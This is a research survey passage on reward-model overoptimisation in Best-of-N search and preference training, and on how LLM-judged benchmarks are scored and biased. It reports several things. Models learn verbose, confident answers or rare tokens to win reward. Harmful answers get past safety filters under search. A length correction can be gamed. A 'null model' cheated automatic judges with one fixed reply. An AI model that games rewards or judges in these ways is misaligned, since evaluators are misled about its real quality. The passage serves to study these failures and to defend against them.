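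Yu and colleagues lower the scores of unfamiliar answers, a method they call caution. A small network learns from the language model's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. It predicts well for similar answers and badly for unusual ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest result. It needs no human labels and adds about as much compute as scoring the answer once more.

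The table gives accuracy on the three benchmarks, first at the best N and then at N = 512. MATH-500 contains competition maths problems.

| Benchmark | Reward model only | Reward model with caution | Caution penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

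On GSM8K the method removes most of the decline. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy improves steadily with N, but in their table it falls 1.5 points from its peak. Their headline gain of 15.5% is relative, and it compares the method's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. The gain is 9.6 points when both are measured at N = 512, and 3.3 points when each is measured at its best N.

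On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model. Choosing the most familiar answer also worked well on questions with one correct result, where a model's typical answers tend to follow the requested format. It might work badly on a request for a poem or an unusual gift idea, where the best answer may be unlike the others. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work on alignment tasks too, but they tested it only on reasoning.

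The third approach limits how far selection can move from the original distribution. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a common arrangement in which an imperfect safety filter removes harmful answers and Best-of-N chooses among the rest. If 1% of samples are harmful, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, Best-of-N returns a harmful answer at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% with 500. This can happen even when the filter is very accurate on average.

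The main experiment used 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Meta's Llama Guard 3 served as the filter, and a separate classifier decided which answers were actually unsafe. The experiment compared two reward models on the same answers.

| Reward model | Unsafe answers chosen, N = 1 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 9.1% | 6.8% |

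More search made the system less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. At N = 256, the filter left only unsafe answers to choose from in just 1.6% of cases. The rest of the difference came from how often an unsafe answer outscored the best safe one, which was 11.7% with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

Wachi and colleagues also tried a version of the selection rule that stays closer to the filtered distribution. Its theoretical limit on unsafe choices doesn't grow with N, and with Beaver it kept the unsafe rate nearer to that of a random choice among the answers that passed the filter. With Skywork, though, it chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain Best-of-N, because staying closer to the filtered distribution also gives up the benefit of a good reward model.

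### Preference optimisation has the same problem

DPO trains without a separate reward model, but the reward implicit in its loss comes from the same limited preference pairs and can be wrong in the same ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) tested whether models trained with DPO and similar methods follow the pattern that Gao and colleagues found. Because these methods have no reward model score to track, the study plotted win rate, as judged by GPT-4, against KL divergence.

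The win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. The formula for reinforcement learning, d · (α − β · log d), fitted best, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting the loss for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

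Lambert describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning from a reward model. Training reward keeps climbing, but scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline. The reward model's score also improves on prompts held out from training, so the usual check for overfitting does not catch the problem. His examples include models that learn to give verbose, confident-sounding answers or to repeat rare tokens that happen to score well.

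Search and training differ in how easily an operator can go too far and recover, though neither is inherently safer. Best-of-128 has a KL divergence of at most 3.9 nats from the SFT model, and doubling the number of candidates adds only about 0.7. Training has no such limit. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty on divergence, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. An operator who finds that N = 64 is past the peak can lower it to 6 immediately, while a team that has trained too far needs an earlier saved copy of the model or a new training run. Either way, someone must first notice the decline. If a benchmark's judge model shares the reward model's bias toward long answers, the score can keep rising after people have started to prefer shorter ones.

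## How instruction-following benchmarks are built and scored

Papers on search and preference optimisation mostly report results on three benchmarks in which a judge model compares or grades the answers. Some also report results on IFEval, in which a program checks the answers.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 80, each with a follow-up | 500 | 541 |
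| Origin | five public test sets | written by hand | questions from Chatbot Arena users | generated, then edited by hand |
| Baseline | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | none | GPT-4 (March 2023) | none |
| Scorer | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | a program |
| Score | average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer | average grade out of ten | win rate against the baseline | share of instructions or prompts obeyed |

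### AlpacaEval 2

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, wanted test prompts like those people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot from Stanford. They could not release the real prompts for privacy reasons, so they mixed five public test sets to resemble them: 252 prompts from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. The prompts are everyday requests, such as help with handwriting, ideas for children's toys or the causes of the Great Depression. They average only 165 characters, according to *alpaca_eval*, a guide to the EvalScope testing toolkit.

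The model under test answers each prompt, and the judge compares its answer with the baseline's, with the two shown in random order. AlpacaEval 2 scores each prompt by the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer, rather than as a win or loss. The win rate (WR) is the average of these probabilities over all 805 prompts. If the probabilities on four prompts were 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the win rate would be 40%. The baseline would score 50% against itself. GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge, so it compares every answer with its own.

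Answer length has a large effect on this score. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be as concise as possible, and its win rate fell from 50% to 22.9%. Telling it to give as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%.

### Length control, step by step

The length-controlled win rate (LC), an estimate of the win rate at equal length, comes from a regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt:

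P(judge prefers the model) = σ( a + b · tanh(d/s) + c · g ).

Here σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability in the DPO loss, and a is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. The length difference between the two answers is d, and s is the standard deviation of that difference over all prompts. The function tanh keeps the length term between −b and b, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from growing further. The number g describes how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and c sets how much that matters for this model. The calculation has four steps:

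1. Fit one regression to all the models on the leaderboard, more than 120 of them, to estimate g for each prompt.
2. Keep those values of g and fit a, b and c for the tested model alone. Adding a model to the leaderboard then leaves everyone else's score unchanged.
3. Set d to zero on every prompt and calculate the predicted probability again.
4. Average these predictions over the 805 prompts.

Suppose a model has a = −0.8 and b = 0.6, and on a prompt with g = 0 its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.46, so the predicted probability is σ(−0.34) = 42%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.8) = 31%.

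The correction can reverse the ranking of two models. The figures below come from the March 2024 leaderboard, and the second row shows a Mistral model that combined DPO with Best-of-16.

| Model | Average length (characters) | WR | LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, DPO and Best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6 | 38.1 |

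The Mistral model leads GPT-4 by 11 points on WR but trails it by 8 on LC. Converting the percentages to log-odds, the quantity inside σ, shows roughly how large each correction is. Length had raised the Mistral model's log-odds by about 0.22, while brevity had lowered GPT-4's by about 0.69. The second correction is about three times the first, although GPT-4's answers were only slightly further from the baseline's length. This is possible because the regression fits b separately for each model.

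### What length control leaves out

The regression treats the whole effect of length as bias. If a longer answer wins because it covers a case the user needed, LC removes some of that credit along with the credit for padding. It also doesn't correct for other features that can sway a judge, such as bulleted lists, or for a judge's preference for its own style.

Length still affects scores somewhat after the correction. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a length-controlled score of 21.6 when Dubois and colleagues asked for concise answers and 33.8 when they asked for detailed ones. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can omit something useful. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but the p-value was 0.07, so the improvement could be chance.

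A developer could also game the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. This nearly useless system had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a plain regression attributed its losses to short answers and gave it an LC score of 25.9. The released version penalises large values of b, which lowers the score to 12.2, still more than three times the raw rate. A high LC score with a very low WR is therefore a reason to read the answers.

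### MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces MT-Bench, which has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has a second turn that depends on the first. For example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A.

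The usual MT-Bench score is the average of the grades a judge model gives to each answer. The judge is given a single conversation, with no other model's answers to compare. For maths and similar questions, it can also be given a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues warn that grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences that a direct comparison would reveal, and that absolute grades are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

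### Arena-Hard

Many of the prompts Chatbot Arena collects from real users are greetings or simple trivia that almost any model can handle. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built a pipeline to find the demanding ones. They removed duplicates, non-English text and multi-turn conversations from a set of 200,000 prompts and grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

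The prompt "Yo, what up my brother" had none of the seven qualities, while a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video had all of them. The resulting benchmark leans towards programming and other technical problems, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and is better suited to comparing coding assistants than general chatbots.

The judge does more in Arena-Hard than in AlpacaEval 2. *JudgeBench* (2024) contrasts Arena-Hard's prompt with one adapted from AlpacaFarm, in which the judge simply names the better answer. Arena-Hard's judge first writes its own answer to the question, then compares both models' answers with it and looks for mistakes and missing information. It gives one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one side through a tie to "significantly better" for the other. It judges each prompt twice, swapping the answers' positions, for 1,000 verdicts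 per model. A Bradley-Terry model, the formula that also underlies reward models, turns these into a win rate against GPT-4. Heavy losses lower the score more than narrow ones.

Li and colleagues extended length control to formatting by adding terms for headings, bold text and lists to the regression. When they told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to explain things in as much detail as possible, its ordinary score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, below the normal version's 41.7. Telling the model to use as much formatting as possible barely changed its ordinary score, at 44.9, but lowered its style-controlled score to 34.9. Either the extra formatting had made up for worse content or the regression subtracted too much, and we can't tell which from these scores.

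### How large a gap has to be

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of everything people might ask, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Treat each verdict as a win or a loss. For a 35% win rate on 805 prompts, the standard error is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 805) = 0.017, or 1.7 points.

For two models tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single model, or 2.4 points. The gap must therefore reach 1.96 × 2.4 = 4.7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The true standard error on AlpacaEval 2 is somewhat smaller because the judge's probabilities vary less than outright wins and losses, which is consistent with the 1.4 points Meng and colleagues reported.

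In practice, both models answer the same prompts, which removes much of the noise from the comparison. A prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, so an unlucky draw of prompts lowers both scores. Here is an example with invented counts for models A and B.

| | B beats the baseline | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| A beats the baseline | 200 | 82 |
| A loses | 50 | 473 |

A wins on 282 prompts (35.0%) and B on 250 (31.1%), a gap of 4.0 points. By the calculation for separate samples, that is too small to count. But the models had the same result on 673 prompts, which contribute nothing to the difference. Only the other 132 matter, and the standard error of the gap is

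√(132 − 32²/805) / 805 = 0.014, or 1.4 points.

The gap is now 2.8 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This calculation needs the verdict on every prompt for both models, which cannot be recovered from average scores. A reader who has only the averages should be cautious about any gap below about five points.

Sampling error covers only the choice of prompts, but a new training run, a different judge or different generation settings can also change the score. Li and colleagues list Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at 55.7 on their leaderboard and at 44.5 in their experiment on style, a gap much larger than the leaderboard's 95% intervals of about two points either way. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 23.3 and 23.1 in the same two places, so the gap probably comes from how they ran Llama. The intervals are also too narrow if their resampling treated the two verdicts on each prompt as independent,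 since both verdicts concern the same pair of answers.

### Why 80 questions separate models poorly

The standard error of a benchmark's average score shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a benchmark with a tenth of the prompts has about three times the error. Assuming MT-Bench grades have a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, the standard error of the average over its 80 questions is 0.22 points. Two models tested on separate sets of 80 questions would need to differ by about 0.6 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

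MT-Bench scores differ little between preference-tuning methods. Liao and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 8.1 before tuning and that its eleven preference-tuned versions all scored between 8.0 and 8.3. SimPO scored 8.0, slightly below the untuned model, although it had greatly raised the LC score on AlpacaEval 2. Liao and colleagues say that MT-Bench has "low discriminative power" and suggest that the likely causes are the small question set and the grading of single answers. Scores above 8 out of 10 also leave little room for improvement.

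Li and colleagues measured the same weakness on 20 models, ranging in quality from Llama-2-70B-Chat to GPT-4 Turbo, by counting the pairs whose 95% intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 23% of the 190 pairs, AlpacaEval 2 with length control 83%, and Arena-Hard 87%. Arena-Hard used fewer prompts than AlpacaEval 2 but did slightly better, probably because harder prompts expose more differences. MT-Bench still ranked the 20 models in roughly the same order as Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.90. MT-Bench can show that one model is far better than another, but a tie on it is very weak evidence that search has matched training.

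### IFEval replaces the judge with a program

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, avoided the need for a judge by testing only instructions that a simple program can check. They chose 25 types, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword, an answer entirely in lowercase or an exact closing phrase. To make the prompts, they attached one to three of these instructions to a basic request, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand.

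IFEval has two main scores. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions that a model follows, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it follows all of them. An answer that meets two of three instructions gets two thirds of the credit for instruction-level accuracy and none for prompt-level accuracy. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions and followed every instruction on 76.9% of the prompts.

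Automated checks can misjudge answers. If the prompt demands a particular closing line and the model puts that line in bold, a strict text match fails because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a loose score, which accepts an answer if it passes after any combination of the formatting marks, the first line and the last line is removed. This helps models that open with "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an answer that was over its word limit, because removing lines shortens it.

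The scoring program checks only the verifiable instructions, such as a word limit. One of Zhou and colleagues' prompts asks for a funny name for a new time zone and tells the model to repeat the request first. The sample answer repeats the request and then offers five names instead of one. It passes, and would have passed even if none of the names were funny. Another prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words, and an answer with the wrong name could still meet the word limit. Zhou and colleagues left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because people disagree about what would satisfy them, although much of what users want is of that kind.

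A method can therefore do well on IFEval and badly on a judged benchmark, or the reverse. In Liao and colleagues' results on Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPO scored 5.3 points higher than DPO on LC but 4.9 points lower on IFEval. The same pattern held on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With 541 prompts, the IFEval gaps are within the range of chance for separate samples, although they point the same way on both models. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026) found a similar split in supervised fine-tuning, where selecting better training examples raised scores on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but models trained on the full dataset still scored higher on IFEval.

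### Newer benchmarks and current models

Most of IFEval's successors also use checkable constraints, but more varied ones. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench, which add new kinds of constraint and combine more of them in one prompt. M-IFEval adds rules specific to French, Japanese and Spanish. CFBench covers realistic Chinese requests but relies mainly on a judge model with a checklist, which brings back the problem IFEval was meant to avoid. MM-IFEval-Pro itself covers Chinese and English and tests models that also take images. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) uses instructions that contradict the conventions a model learned in training.

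Benchmarks also need new constraints because developers now use programmatic checks in training, through reinforcement learning that rewards a model whenever a program accepts its answer. A model trained on IFEval's 25 instruction types could score well on them without getting better at other kinds of instructions.

Arena-Hard has a second version, with separate scores for hard prompts and creative writing. *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a page on Wizwand, which collects published results, gives figures from September 2025. It lists DeepSeek R1 at 57.4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 54.2 and OpenAI's o3-mini at 50, which suggests that o3-mini is the new baseline. For the first version, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists 72 models, and the top ten are all from 2024. o1-mini leads with 79%, and third, fourth and fifth place are only 0.2 points apart, which is too close to rank them.

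AlpacaEval 2 still uses its 2023 baseline. The SimPO-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B already had a length-controlled score of 72.4 in 2024, which leaves the much stronger models released since limited room to score higher. The *AlpacaEval 2.0* page on LLM Stats, another aggregator, lists scores for only four models, led by an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM. EvalScope reports only the raw win rate, so a score labelled "AlpacaEval 2" may not be length-controlled.

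The benchmark is still useful for the small models used in most comparisons of search and training. In Liao and colleagues' results, the best method improves on the untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct by far more than sampling error, but average scores alone cannot rank the four best methods.

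## How far the judge model can be trusted

If a judge model's mistakes are random, they pull every win rate towards 50% but rarely change which of two methods scores higher over hundreds of prompts. A judge that consistently favours one kind of answer, such as long ones, is a bigger problem, because adding prompts does not reduce the error. How often a judge agrees with people is therefore only a first check, since it does not show whether the judge's mistakes are random or consistent.

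### Agreement with people

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and this limits how well any judge can predict their choices. In the original MT-Bench study, two people gave the same verdict about 63% of the time when ties counted as a verdict and 81% when they did not. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, compares its own judges against these figures. When Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm, their pool of simulated judges matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%).

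In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench's human labels and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The table shows six of the judges. Each judge saw every MT-Bench pair in both orders, and the last column shows how far its rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%.

| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | κ, MT-Bench | Agreement, JudgeBench | Order bias (points) |
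|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 8.3 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

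κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Chance explains only part of the drop from about 85% agreement to a κ of about 0.5, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance alone. If the three verdicts (A, B and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a κ of nearly 0.8. Their agreement figures leave out pairs that people called a tie, but their κ probably includes them. At the same chance level, a κ of 0.5 corresponds to 67% agreement. This is close to the results in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), where five judges matched people on 58% to 66% of 400 MT-Bench pairs with ties included. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to involve answers that people considered equally good.

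Newer judges are much better at recognising correct answers but hardly better at predicting which answer people prefer. On MT-Bench, noise in the human labels leaves little room for improvement. Judges agree more with people on tasks where people agree more with each other. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human annotators had an average κ of 0.80 with each other, and 27 of 54 judge models reached the human level.

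The 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested did not include GPT-4 Turbo, the judge that AlpacaEval 2 uses. GPT-4 Turbo is older than all of them, so the 2026 models' results are weak evidence of how reliable it is.

### Answer order

Some judges favour the answer in a particular position. Qwen 3 8B gave some of the most repeatable verdicts in the Norman study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.99, but it also had the largest order bias. Repeatability alone is not evidence of a good judge, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless.

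The size and direction of a judge's order bias depend on the task as well as the model. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on pairs of summaries. When the order changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict, it favoured the second summary 83% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an order bias of 4 points on MT-Bench, but on the summaries it chose whichever came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for one. A correction measured on one benchmark may therefore worsen the bias on another.

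Soumik found an order bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, but measured it with pairs of identical answers, which a judge can call a tie. The problem is larger when the answers differ and the judge has to choose. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used judges from four families of open-weight models and found that 55% of verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places, compared with the 50% expected if the judges chose at random.

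A reversal suggests that the judge cannot tell the answers apart. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with JudgeBench's reference labels. The verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the answers did not change the verdict, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did, which is no better than guessing.

AlpacaEval 2 shows the judge the answers in random order, so order bias favours neither method, but it shrinks the measured differences between them. Suppose the judge ignores the content on a fifth of the prompts and picks the first answer. A model with a true win rate of 45% would then score 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 50 = 46%, and one with a true win rate of 35% would score 38%. The gap between them would fall from 10 points to 8.

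### Length and formatting

To isolate the effect of length, Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie or slightly prefer the shorter answer. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter one. A second test compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

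| Judge | Bias towards the padded answer | Bias towards Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With only 50 pairs, the two small negative scores for length could be due to chance. When Soumik instead cut complete answers to 40% of their length, each of the five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they can detect when an answer is missing something.

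Norman and colleagues reported almost no length bias. Across 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the verdict never exceeded 0.011. But they tested only one judging prompt and used ordinary answers, where length and quality vary together. Soumik's test is better evidence about padding because both of its answers have the same content.

Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama, for which the two were about equal. Controlling for length does not correct for the effect of formatting. People may find formatted text easier to read, so Soumik asked two annotators to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the preference for Markdown is specific to the judges.

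### The judge's own style

A judge may favour answers that resemble its own. This bias is hard to measure because, as *Play Favorites* (2025) points out, a judge's own answers may deserve the high scores it gives them.

Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias towards its own model's answers by comparing different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a bias of 7.6 points. The bias was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Yi and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other models gives a gap of 16 points, but much of that arises because Qwen's answers were the strongest.

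The judges were usually larger or smaller versions of the models they favoured, so they were not recognising their own text. Familiar wording may explain the preference. Judges gave tokens in answers from their own model family about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers, and adjusting for this reduced their preference for their own family by 61%. Adding human verdicts to the analysis did not reduce the preference.

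The bias is large compared with the gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval 2's top ten, which had a median of 1.09 points. However, the judges in this experiment were open-weight models from 2024 and matched human consensus on only 57% of pairs, so the bias may be larger or smaller for GPT-4 Turbo.

### What the remedies repair

Soumik also compared several ways of making judges more reliable. With order swapping, the judge compares the answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. With a written rubric, the judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth before it decides. With step-by-step reasoning, it analyses the answers first. The combined method uses all three. The table shows agreement with the reference labels, averaged over the five judges. LLMBar contains pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive.

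| Method | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Order swapping | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Written rubric | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| All three | 68.2% | 70.9% |

Order swapping lowers accuracy on LLMBar because it turns some correct verdicts into ties, and a tie is never the correct answer on LLMBar. This matters less for a benchmark that reports a win rate, since a tie counts as half a win for each side. The averages also hide large differences between judges. The combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-4o's by less than one percentage point.

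None of these methods reliably removed style biases. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's bias towards Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, but the combined method raised it to 0.73. No method reduced length bias in every judge. A rubric can specify the criteria, but the score still depends on whether the judge model classes a padded answer as complete.

Panels work if the judges make different mistakes. Three independent judges that are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. Real panels fall somewhere between these cases:

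- According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), earlier work found that a panel of small judges from different families can match people better than one large judge.
- In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time, but a panel of three models that included it managed only 69.2%.
- In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight judges did worse than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

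The choice of panel members also affects the results. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of their panel changed 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel that represented each family equally.

### A model that gives one answer to everything

In October 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed how far a judge's score can depart from quality. They built a "null model", which ignores the prompt and always returns the same text. A person would never prefer such a reply, but GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, gave it these scores:

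| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, first turn only | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The benchmarks' existing safeguards did not prevent this. Arena-Hard judges every prompt with the two responses in both orders, and length control on AlpacaEval 2 made the problem worse by raising the win rate above its raw value of 76.9%.

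Zheng and colleagues called for anti-cheating measures, but it is unclear whether the maintainers of the three benchmarks have since adopted any that would stop this attack. The remedies in the previous section target a judge's ordinary biases, not deliberate manipulation. Reading a few answers would expose a null model at once, as would a program that checks whether a model's answers change with the prompt.

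The replies came from a deliberate attack, and ordinary search or preference optimisation would be very unlikely to produce them by accident. The result therefore justifies inspecting the answers behind a surprising score, but not dismissing every published comparison.

### When the reward model and the judge share a taste

The bias most relevant to comparing search with training arises when the reward model and the judge favour the same superficial features, such as length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews evidence that reward models can learn to reward length and that GPT-4 judges tend to prefer longer answers of similar quality.

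Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's quality and its style, where style covers features that do not make the answer better. If both are independent and standard normal, half of the winner's advantage is real quality, as in the earlier example with random errors. The reward has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the best of 16 answers scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-16 therefore raises the reward by 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is style. The credit that Best-of-16 receives depends on the judge:

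| What the judge rewards | Gain from Best-of-16 | Win rate against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and style | 2.50 | 94% |
| Quality only | 1.25 | 83% |
| Quality, with an equal penalty for the style | 0 | 50% |

A judge that rewards style as well as quality can reverse a comparison. For example, a DPO model trained on labels from people who ignore style might gain 1.50 in quality and nothing in style. A judge that rewards both would put Best-of-16 ahead, by 2.50 to 1.50, while a judge that rewards only quality would put the DPO model ahead, by 1.50 to 1.25.

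Training can benefit in the same way. In the "Instruct" setting used for SimPO, a reward model picks the best and worst of five answers for each training pair. With the same assumptions, the two answers differ by 3.29 in reward on average, and half of that difference is style. The DPO and SimPO losses use only which answer the reward model scored higher, so the trained model learns the style along with the quality. GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback labels used in the "Base" setting, and AlpacaEval 2's judge is a later version of GPT-4.

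If search and training use the same reward model, a judge that shares its biases inflates both results. In this simple model, the judge would still rank the two methods correctly, but the gap between them would look twice as large as the real difference in quality. The judge is most likely to rank them wrongly when they use different reward models or labels and only one of these shares the judge's biases.

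Reward models differ in their length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether they could pick the correct one of two maths solutions when one was concise and the other verbose. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen, the figures were 71.0% and 84.9%. A search guided by the DeBERTa model would probably gain more from a judge that favours length than a search guided by the Skywork model.

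### How a judge's taste reaches a trained model

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025, *Preference Leakage*) measured how much a judge favours models trained on its answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. Each large model then judged the small models' answers to Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

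The leakage score is the percentage by which the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%, roughly equivalent to one judge giving a student 62% and the other 38%.

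For DPO, the large models only chose the better of two existing answers, as a GPT-4 labeller or a reward model does, and did not write any training answers. The leakage score averaged 5.2%, with 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. Labels alone can therefore pass a judge's preferences to a trained model, though much less strongly than the judge's own text does. A score of 5.2% is equivalent to a difference of about 5 points between the two judges' win rates for the same model, which could decide a close comparison.

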